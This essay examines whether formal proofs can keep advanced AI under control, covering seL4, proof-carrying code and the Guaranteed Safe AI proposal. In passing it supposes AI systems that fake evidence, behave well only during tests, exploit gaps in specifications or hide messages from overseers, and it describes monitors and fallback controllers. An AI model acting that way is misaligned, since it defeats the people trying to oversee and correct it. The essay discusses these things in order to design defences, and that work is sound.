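# Proving that advanced AI systems meet human-specified requirements: the feasibility dispute and its challenge problems

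## What a formal proof about a computer system shows

Formal verification means proving, in logic that a machine can check, that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to a few demanding programs, including an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack. Some researchers want to apply it to artificial intelligence. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people can control very capable AI only if the AI, or the code and hardware it uses, comes with a proof that it meets human-written requirements. Sceptics reply that nobody can write such proofs for the things that matter, or that the proofs would guarantee less than they appear to. Much of the dispute depends on what a proof about a computer system consists of and what it leaves out.

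### The parts of a proof

A formal proof shows that a system meets its specification, which is the requirement written in a language precise enough for a machine to process. In early 2026 an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs. The agent then proved that, for any data under one gigabyte and at any compression level, its code gives back the original after compressing and then decompressing it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, prints the theorem in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). The theorem is exact but narrower than "the library works", because two programs that merely copied their input would also satisfy it. The research group Trustworthy Systems warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

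A proof also needs a mathematical object, so engineers write a model of the physical chip that describes what each instruction does to the machine's memory and registers. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) uses a model of a processor and a Linux process to specify that a program never crashes. The program, SafeJIT, is a small engine that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, partly by generating new machine code as it goes. In the model, any event that would crash the program, such as an illegal instruction or a read from forbidden memory, is a state with no next step. The theorem can then be very short: from any starting state, with any input, every state the program can reach is either an exit state or has a next step, so the program never crashes. Ebner did not try to prove that the program computes the right answers.

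A formal proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a rule of logic. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and a small program inside it, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the result. De Moura puts the size of a suitable checker at a few thousand lines. Once a proof passes, nobody has to trust whoever found it or understand how they found it. This makes proof-carrying code (software delivered with its own proof) conceivable, and it is why so many people now want AI to write the proofs.

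Solvers can settle some problems without anyone writing a proof. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds none after covering every possibility, it reports that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays or machine words. To check a program, an engineer asks the solver for an input that violates the specification. Any input it finds reveals a bug, and a report that none exists amounts to a proof that the program meets the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that solvers work without human guidance but only on restricted classes of problems. De Moura created the SMT solver Z3 before he created Lean. Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, according to slides that Lean published in 2026, but minor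 edits to the code broke its proofs about whole programs. In a proof assistant, a person or an AI supplies the argument, including intermediate results that a solver would never find. This takes far more work but can prove far harder theorems. Engineers also combine the methods. Ebner's proofs use a SAT solver for questions about patterns of bits, and a separate checker, itself proved correct, verifies the solver's answers.

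The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* includes only the specification and the proof checker, provided that a verified compiler translates the program, but this omits the machine that runs it. The developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel give a longer list in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that the hardware behaves as their model predicts, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, that 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a proper initial state, and that no attached device bypasses the processor and overwrites the kernel's memory. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions first.

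Proof checkers occasionally fail. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug, which illustrates why it is useful to have several checkers. However, Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single crafted proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

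### Testing and proof

The usual alternative to a proof is to run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. If a function takes two 64-bit numbers, each number has 2^64 possible values, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. Most programs take far more than 128 bits of input.

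Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of computer science, made the same calculation for a much smaller case in *On the reliability of programs*. His university's computer could multiply about 16,000 pairs of 27-bit numbers a second, so trying every pair once would have taken 30,000 years. He concluded that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He argued that testing is all one can do with a mechanism treated as a black box, so one has to look inside and use its structure to reason about all the cases together.

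A proof covers many cases at once by working with variables instead of specific values. But testing has the advantage of running on the real machine, with the real compiler and memory, while a proof is about a model of the system. The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every change to their code. Some of these tests exercise the parts that are assumed correct in the proofs. Others check the specification by confirming that the kernel does what its designers intended.

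### A valid proof about the wrong machine

Binary search is the standard way to find an entry in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Two positions, lo and hi, mark the ends of the range still being searched, and the program computes the middle as (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. The search depends on this midpoint lying between lo and hi.

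For whole numbers the proof takes a few lines. Suppose lo ≤ hi.

1. Adding lo to both sides gives 2·lo ≤ lo + hi.
2. Adding hi to both sides instead gives lo + hi ≤ 2·hi.
3. Halving both results gives lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi.
4. Rounding down cannot lift the value above hi. Nor can it push the value below lo, because lo is itself a whole number and rounding down stops at the largest whole number that does not exceed the value.

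That proves the claim for infinitely many pairs. But the program may run on a machine that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign. The largest number such a machine can hold is 2,147,483,647. If lo is 1.5 billion and hi is 2 billion, both fit, but their sum, 3.5 billion, does not. On most machines the result wraps around, so it is too small by 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. The machine gets −794,967,296 for the sum and −397,483,648 for the midpoint, which is not a position in the list.

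The proof is about whole numbers, and every step is correct for them, but Step 1 is false for 32-bit words.

This happened to Jon Bentley, who proved a binary search correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. The bug went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that his own version, in Java's standard library, had contained the same bug for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The bug appears only in lists of roughly a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. One repair is to compute lo + (hi − lo)/2, which gives 1.75 billion in the example and never produces a number larger than hi. Bloch's original repair for C was also faulty because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined, as a reader pointed out in 2008.

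Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one has to test it too. A reading more favourable to proof is that Bentley needed a better model. Given 32-bit numbers, the solver-based tool SBV finds the overflow automatically and returns an example in which the midpoint is −1. The seL4 team similarly wrote their specification mostly in terms of 32-bit words so that limits on size would be visible in it.

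I think both readings are still defensible, because even a faithful model covers only the gaps that somebody has thought of. Ebner's project had this problem in 2026. After a program writes new machine code, a processor may go on using old instructions from its cache, a small fast memory, until the program has the cache cleared. The first version of Ebner's model had no instruction cache, so SafeJIT was provably safe in the model even though the real program did not handle a failure to clear the cache. A second flaw was even more like the midpoint bug. The model placed all memory at low addresses, but on some real machines an address could be too large for the space SafeJIT reserved for it. The proof had exposed neither problem. Ebner found them by asking a different AI system where the assumptions were unrealistic. Once the model was corrected, the existing proofs stopped working, and the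 failures showed which code needed changing.

### What seL4 cost

For most of the past two decades, people looked to seL4 to judge how much work a serious proof takes. It is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

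The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract gives the effect of each operation but not the method. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run. The second adds the method, in this case a search through queues in order of priority. The third is the C code. The team proved that each step of a more detailed description matches a step that the description above it permits, so the abstract specification allows everything the C code does.

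The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers about 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems. The proof, with its libraries, runs to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving it took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and general groundwork and 11 into seL4 itself. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works this out as 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. Klein and colleagues expected that a second kernel of the same kind would need only 6 person-years of proof. (Ebner's proof, for the weaker property of never crashing, has 485,000 lines for about 6,500 lines of C, and AI agents wrote it in four weeks.)

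Re-verifying the kernel after changes also took a lot of work. One new feature touched less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the feature disrupted invariants throughout the kernel. Invariants are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation.

Verifying the seL4 kernel uncovered 144 defects in its C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing errors. In one place the code compared a signal from the hardware with the wrong value for "no interrupt", although the rest of the kernel used the right one. seL4's developers report that since 2009 nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code, while they have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including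 the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. This is the developers' own count, but the same people wrote both kinds of code, so skill alone is a poor explanation of the difference.

### Why a neural network is a different object

A programmer who writes a binary search or a kernel has a reason for each line, and much of the work of proof is making those reasons explicit. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems, has far fewer such reasons to draw on. Its hand-written code is fairly short and mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of them, which nobody chose individually. A training procedure adjusted them little by little until the network's outputs scored well. An engineer can read every weight and prove that the code multiplies correctly, but that proof would also hold for a network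 whose weights made it dangerous. Proving something about the behaviour itself would require a specification of, say, a truthful answer or a harmless plan, and an explanation of why these particular weights produce it. Nobody has either in full for large networks, so developers still rely heavily on trying inputs and looking at the outputs, a method Dijkstra thought hopeless for a 27-bit multiplier.

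## The case for proof as the only way to control AGI

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also think that large neural networks are too messy to verify. They want to use such networks to write ordinary software and proofs about it, and to build hardware that runs only software with such proofs. They hope this will control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. In their subtitle, they call this "the only path to controllable AGI". Their claim that it is the only path depends largely on the opponent they have in mind.

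### An opponent smarter than any human

Security engineers judge a design by what a capable attacker could do to it. In 2023 AI systems could already write code, plan attacks and deceive people. Tegmark and Omohundro treat these abilities as a minimum and expect every AGI to hack computers as well as the best human hackers. The attacker may be the AI itself or a person using it. Caution by companies would not solve the problem, because powerful models also circulate freely. The weights of one Meta model leaked within a week of its release to researchers, and an anonymous hacker turned an open-source chatbot into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

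They consider alignment (training AI systems to behave as people prefer) valuable but inadequate against such an attacker. They cite a theoretical result that if training weakens a bad behaviour without eliminating it, hostile prompts can still bring it out. Evidence of good behaviour does not reassure them either, because an intelligent adversary can fake evidence and manipulate the people who assess it.

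No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. A proof that no input can let an outsider into a computer covers even the inputs no human would have thought of, so it holds however intelligent the attacker is. But an attacker can still look for places where the real computer differs from the model in the theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to extend the proofs to the hardware and include the attacker's capabilities in the model.

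They accept that a system could be safe even if no one has written a proof. But people would then have to rely on it without a guarantee, and a stronger intelligence could find any hidden flaw. They also argue, from Gödel's completeness theorem, that a finite system with no proof of safety must have such a flaw. So they would accept a lot of inconvenience and expense. They put the world's economic output in 2023 at $105 trillion and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion.

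### Hard to find, easy to check

An AI that can find proofs beyond any human may also be able to deceive the humans who read them. The proposal avoids this problem because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are 2^40 strings of length 40, or about a trillion. A checker only has to read one finished proof, which takes time proportional to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a very simple proof language. It can check proofs of anything provable in standard set theory, which covers nearly all of mathematics.

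A proof is also easier to find if the problem splits into parts. If the 40-symbol proof has two independent halves, searching for each separately means trying at most 2 × 2^20 strings, about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to be good at suggesting such splits. Good programmers already build large programs from small parts and have an informal argument for why each part works.

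An untrusted AI may therefore write the program and the proof, but never the checker. A malicious AI can fail to produce a proof, or decline to, but it cannot get a false one past a correct checker. One objection is that no human could understand a proof about something as complex as a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people need to understand only the specification and the checker. The proposal depends on that small checker being correct, and a bug like the one in Lean's proof checker could defeat it.

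### Proof-carrying code

The idea of delivering software with its own proof dates from the 1990s. George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted an operating-system kernel to run small programs from untrusted users. The usual solution was to check each operation as the program ran, which was slow. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), they did all the checking before the program started.

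In their simplest example, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user, consisting of a tag and a data word. Users may read their own entry, but they may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and they may never change the tag. One user writes a program of seven machine instructions that adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it.

1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy. It contains the access rules, the rules of logic that a proof may use, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the access rules.
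2. The user applies this procedure to the seven instructions. It works backwards from the last instruction and collects a condition for each use of memory. The resulting statement is that, for every possible address of the entry and every possible content of memory, the program may read the tag and the data word, and may write the data word if the tag is not zero.
3. A theorem prover on the user's side proves the statement from the access rules. One step uses the fact that adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8 gives back the original address. Because the machine's arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, the rule for this step requires the address to be a valid 64-bit number. Bentley's proof of binary search had left out this sort of detail.
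4. The user sends the kernel a single file with the instructions and the proof.
5. The kernel works out the logical statement again from the instructions it has received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement. This takes 1.4 milliseconds. The program can then run at full speed with no further checks.

If someone alters the instructions in transit, the kernel will usually derive a different statement, and the proof will not match it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is safe too. The kernel does not need a signature or information about the sender.

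Necula and Lee also tried this on four packet filters, programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants to receive. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover they called a toy, and a programmer sometimes had to add a new fact about arithmetic to it. The checker, about five pages of C code, took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Even for these tiny programs, checking a proof was thousands of times faster than finding one. The filters ran about ten times faster than standard filters, which the kernel interprets and checks as they run.

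None of these filters contained a loop, and the policy covered little more than memory access. The processor model left out the cache and timing, which was reasonable for this purpose, although a missing cache later caused trouble for Ebner. Necula and Lee considered generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

Tegmark and Omohundro think AI will remove that obstacle, and that proof-carrying code can then cover far more than memory access. The newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a small step in this direction, a prototype called PC³. The tool automatically attaches a condition to every dangerous operation, and a language model has to prove each condition as it writes the code. In a case study, the model's code provably avoided a common flaw that lets outsiders reach files they should not see. The user did not have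 to write formal logic, but only because the tool's developers had decided in advance which operations were dangerous.

### Chips and contracts

In the 1996 system, everyone trusts the kernel and the machine it runs on. Tegmark and Omohundro also want proof that the machine meets a specification, which would make it "provably compliant hardware". Their examples are a lock that opens only with the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI) that runs only proof-carrying code.

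A provable contract is secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. The name comes from "smart contracts", blockchain programs that carry out transactions exactly as written. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the idea to drones, laboratories and factories. A provable meta-contract controls how people create or change other contracts, for example by requiring a vote. The highest-level meta-contract might contain basic human values that every other contract has to comply with.

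They do not describe the whole process from start to finish, but the parts would fit together roughly as follows. Suppose a company wants to run a new drug-design program in a data centre. Regulators have already set a specification that programs must meet to run on GPUs as powerful as the ones there. The company's AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The GPU checks the proof, and if the check fails, the program never starts. If the check succeeds, the operating system records the result so that the same program does not have to be checked again.

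The program then designs a piece of DNA, which the company sends to a synthesis machine. This machine has its own provable contract and makes the DNA only if a proof shows that the design satisfies the machine's rules. If the company finds the rules too strict, it can change them only through the procedure in the meta-contract. If the company tries to open the GPU and disconnect the checker, sensors detect the tampering and the chip erases its cryptographic keys.

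Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a terrorist group that wants to use an AGI to release an artificial virus. The group would need proofs for the design software, the GPUs, the synthesis machine and the drones that spread the virus. The attack would fail if any one of these proofs were missing. But this defense works only if the group cannot find a machine outside the system, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards. It also requires a formal rule that separates dangerous DNA from harmless DNA, which the paper does not provide.

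Tegmark and Omohundro compare the policy to the regulation of medicines, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug, except that hardware would enforce their policy. They would apply it first to nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then to GPUs, the factories that make them and the factories' suppliers. Today military personnel carry out the rules for launching a nuclear weapon, and an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Tegmark and Omohundro don't want an AGI to control launches either, so they would put launches under the control of a contract with precisely stated conditions.

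### The task they reserve for humans

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a possible path in three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. Establish a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater.

They divide writing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may do every task except writing the specification, which they want humans to control, with an AGI helping to make sure that nothing important is missing.

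In 2023 they thought that machine learning already beat humans at discovering algorithms for many tasks, and that the two hard tasks were writing the code and proving it correct. Both have since become much easier. By October 2026 an AI system had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). As AI takes over the code and the proofs, the proposal's success depends increasingly on the specification.

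A gap in the specification is also more dangerous here than in an ordinary verification project. The developers of seL4 wanted it to work, so they would still try to do something sensible in cases the specification didn't cover. A malicious AI could choose the worst program that the specification allows. An AGI can suggest missing requirements, but no proof checker can tell whether the AGI has left one out on purpose.

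### Why the deployed system would not be a neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, a prediction they call controversial. They argue that networks succeed because of how they learn. A small change in a weight produces a small, calculable change in the network's errors, so training can adjust all the weights in small steps that reduce those errors. Someone looking for a good Python program has no such guidance and faces an exponentially large number of separate candidates. This advantage no longer matters once training is over. The finished network is only one way to organise a large parallel computation, and conventional software could do the same job on the same chips.

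They therefore expect no loss of performance and perhaps a gain. Their evidence is thin. They cite work by Tegmark and two colleagues in which older methods beat neural networks at estimating a function of a few variables between known points. That task is very different from holding a conversation or designing a drug.

An AI could convert its neural network into conventional software by writing down what it knows, as a physicist writes down the law by which objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI might need to be at least as intelligent as a human to do this for all its knowledge, in which case the method could arrive too late. Alternatively, another AI could study the network's weights and extract the algorithm, which would be an automated form of mechanistic interpretability.

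Tegmark (2025), in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, was more hopeful that an AI could write down its own knowledge. He said that cats cannot write code, while humans can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectured that this fraction grows with intelligence, so that systems close to superintelligence would be very good at it. Comparing cats with humans is weak evidence for such a trend, especially as cats also lack language. Humans are also poor at explaining some of the things they do best, such as recognising a face.

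The proposal also has to account for the network that does the learning and writes the proofs. That network needs GPUs too, but a GPU that accepts only proof-carrying code would not run it. Since the specifications are supposed to vary with the risk, one solution might be for engineers to prove something modest about the network, such as that all its output goes to a proof checker, without proving anything about how it works.

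### Replies to some obvious doubts

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Tegmark and Omohundro regard passing such evaluations as necessary for safety but not sufficient. Dijkstra argued similarly that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

They also consider the objection that fully automating verification will take decades, and reply that a few years before GPT-4, most AI researchers thought its abilities were decades away. They could also point to a trend in theorem proving, where an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. Later events have largely supported their view on this point.

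Others think it is too early to work on provable safety when nobody can formally define "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state. One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Others concern cryptocurrencies, private messages and critical infrastructure. Proofs of these would make it harder for criminals to steal a powerful AI system, or for an AI to attack the systems people depend on. As an example of how bad security can be, they mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000". (A provably correct lock would still have opened for anyone who typed eight zeros.)

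This is a good reason to begin now, but it is weaker support for the claim that proof can control AGI, because success with logins and encryption does little to help define harm.

### Before and after the 2023 paper

Omohundro had been working towards this position for more than a decade. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) list properties that one might prove about a program: it uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions, and improves itself only in specified ways. Each property limits the program without requiring a definition of human values. He also warns that proofs are only as good as the model, and that the hardware of the time was not designed for accurate modelling.

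He planned to build a limited, provably safe system on existing hardware and use it to design better hardware for a more capable successor, an approach he called the Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy. He thought such care was necessary because, as he argued in the 2014 journal paper *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves.

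The claim that proof is the only path also predates the paper with Tegmark. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) wrote that an AI that had learned human morality through trial and reward might be safe, but that it was hard to see how anyone could become sure enough to deploy it. He argued that a convincing argument for its safety, if rigorously correct, would be a mathematical proof, and concluded that proof was "the only path that appears to be open to us". This assumes that only a rigorous argument should convince anyone, yet people accept weaker evidence that aircraft are safe. In *Provably Safe AGI*, from May 2023, Omohundro (2023) called current alignment methods too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees, and took the rapid progress of AI theorem provers as a sign that a network of proven contracts was within reach.

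Later that year, in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) proposed making it illegal to build AGI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds. The quantitative option makes this a weaker requirement than the paper's. He and Omohundro later joined Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a broader proposal that also allows probabilistic guarantees.

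In the online essay *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro and Goldhaber (2024) hoped that in 2025 people would adapt an open AI model to write verified software, that the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear, and that GPUs would come to run only constrained models. AI did become much better at verification, but in October 2026 Anthropic still described most software as riddled with bugs.

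In the discussion below the essay, Omohundro wrote that it is enough to demand a simple program or plan from a complex AI, with a proof that this meets the safety requirements. Nobody then needs to understand or constrain the AI itself. If it cannot supply such a proof, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". A commenter replied that applying this rule to every dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". The objection seems strong if the rule is voluntary, since a company that ignored it could move faster than its rivals. A worldwide hardware standard would make the rule impossible to ignore, but the proposal would then depend on political agreement as much as on mathematics. Omohundro had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but he thought a pause would be short-lived, and useful only if people spent the time working out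 how to implement provable safety.

In another online exchange, Omohundro emphasized infrastructure. He proposed designing systems that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break, and protecting AI hardware so that people can limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. The 2023 paper went further and described a hypothetical world in which every deployed AGI consists of proof-carrying code. The infrastructure version is more plausible because it needs specifications for chips and locks but not for good behaviour in general. However, it protects against less, since an AI that persuades people to do something harmful may never have to break into anything.

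Tegmark has concentrated on the software. In his 2025 talk, he urged developers to use their most powerful networks to learn new algorithms, rather than deploying the networks themselves, and then have AI turn the algorithms into verified code. He calls this last step vericoding. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark said, people would ask him to write the program and would then verify it, rather than putting him in the rocket to steer.

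With the Beneficial AI Foundation, a group that develops open verification tools, he is now trying this on the messaging app Signal. The division of labour is close to the one in the 2023 paper. According to the slides of Tegmark (2026), *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, humans write the specifications, AI agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. Humans also review the proofs, but for readability and ease of maintenance. The foundation's software lists every gap and unproved assumption so users can see what they are trusting. One theorem in the slides concerns a routine that stores a very large number in five 64-bit pieces. It states that the output equals the input, apart from multiples of a fixed number p, and that each piece stays below a certain size. The plan is to verify Signal's protocols and individual functions separately at first, then connect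 the two.

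## The case for safety guarantees stated as probabilities

A routine that stores a large number either keeps it intact for every input or doesn't, so a theorem about it needs no probabilities. Whether a self-driving car will hit someone depends on rain, worn brakes and other drivers as well as its software. Nobody can prove that it never will, but an engineer might prove that the chance is below some figure, given a mathematical description of the road. Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want guarantees of this kind for advanced AI. Their approach, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, includes absolute proof as the special case where the bound on the probability of failure is zero.

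Proponents take as examples industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a developer has to state the risk and the assumptions behind it, and a regulator can dispute both. They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Testing can also produce numerical estimates of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a driverless car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (This is optimistic, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing.) But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. An AI might also recognise a test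 and behave well until it is over. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that stronger guarantees need an explicit model of the world.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model takes a state and an action by the AI, and returns the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The safety specification turns these into a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a collision within the next hour. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds that number for a given AI system. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range, which society should ideally set by collective deliberation.

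With a world model, a proof can cover outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Without one, it can cover only the relation between inputs and outputs, for example that the car brakes whenever its camera detects a pedestrian. The model can return a set of probability distributions when nobody knows which is right, and the verifier then has to allow for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

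| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data and code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
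| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by humans | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
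| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

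One system can mix levels. Its designers might model a sensor very strictly and the people around it loosely. For the verifier, the paper requires Level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but its definition is looser and also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Such a guarantee is not much use to someone who has to decide today whether to switch the system on, because the figure available today may still be wrong.

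As in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, nobody has to understand the AI, because the verifier can check its outputs. The authors suspect that a good world model will often be simpler than a good policy (the rule by which an AI chooses its actions). The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is much more complicated. They admit this may not hold in every domain.

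### What a bound adds up to

Suppose a verifier proves that each action an AI takes, in any state it could reach, has a probability of at most 10^-7 of causing serious harm. The chance that at least one of several actions causes harm is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For a million actions, the risk is therefore at most

10^6 × 10^-7 = 0.1.

If each action has at most a 10^-7 probability of failure, the probability of at least one failure in a million actions is at most 0.1, the sum of the individual bounds, even if the failures are dependent. If they are independent, the bound is only slightly lower, at 1 − (1 − 10^-7)^1,000,000, or about 0.095. A system that takes a thousand actions a second would reach a million in about 17 minutes. To keep the total risk over those million actions to 10^-6 by summing the bounds, the verifier would have to prove a bound of 10^-12 for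 each action.

Now suppose that the verifier has proved the total bound of 10^-6, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. In that case the proof no longer applies, and for all anyone has proved, harm could be certain. The overall risk is then at most

0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001.

If a proof bounds the risk within a model at 10^-6, but the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the total risk could be about 1%, ten thousand times the verified figure. Proving that the risk within the model is zero would barely reduce that total. Even if a wrong model led to harm only once in a thousand cases, it would add 10^-5, ten times the verified bound. Beyond a certain point, then, it makes more sense to improve the model than the proof.

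Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation. If a system is provably safe for n steps according to its model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and n at a million, this lower bound is only about 0.37. They consider the calculation a strength because it shows how the guarantee weakens as confidence in the model falls. They also argue that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But someone has to supply ε, and no verifier can prove it. Measuring it in ordinary operation may not be enough, since a capable AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept could end up with the very plans the model is wrong about.

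Many critics doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough to support such guarantees. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replied in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly by arguing that a model can be true without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the guarantee covers every temperature below 50. Likewise, she argues, one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and some things that cannot.

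Human behaviour is a harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A narrow set will omit things real people do, while a wide one will include terrible uses of whatever the AI gives them, so no useful bound follows. A commenter asked Ammann to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology. I don't see how one could be both sound and useful for an AI that talks freely with people.

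Another of Ammann's answers is to guarantee less at a time. One existing design pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. If that is about to become false, the cautious controller takes over. A separate monitor compares what happens with the world model's predictions and also triggers the switch if they disagree.

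Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the critics Ammann was answering, commented that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if one really had a guarantee. The calculation with the 1% suggests that monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor can catch cases where the model is wrong. It can help only if the error shows up before the harm does, while the backup still works. His remark is still a reason to question the name, since most people would not expect a guarantee to need a backup.

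Ammann also considers an AI that hides messages or side effects in its choice among several acceptable solutions. She proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

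### Proofs about probabilistic programs

Probabilistic programs, which can make random choices and update probabilities based on data, are a convenient way to write world models. Verifying such programs is one of Tegmark and Omohundro's challenge problems. It involves proving that supposedly rare disasters are rare and that the program's inferences from its data are correct.

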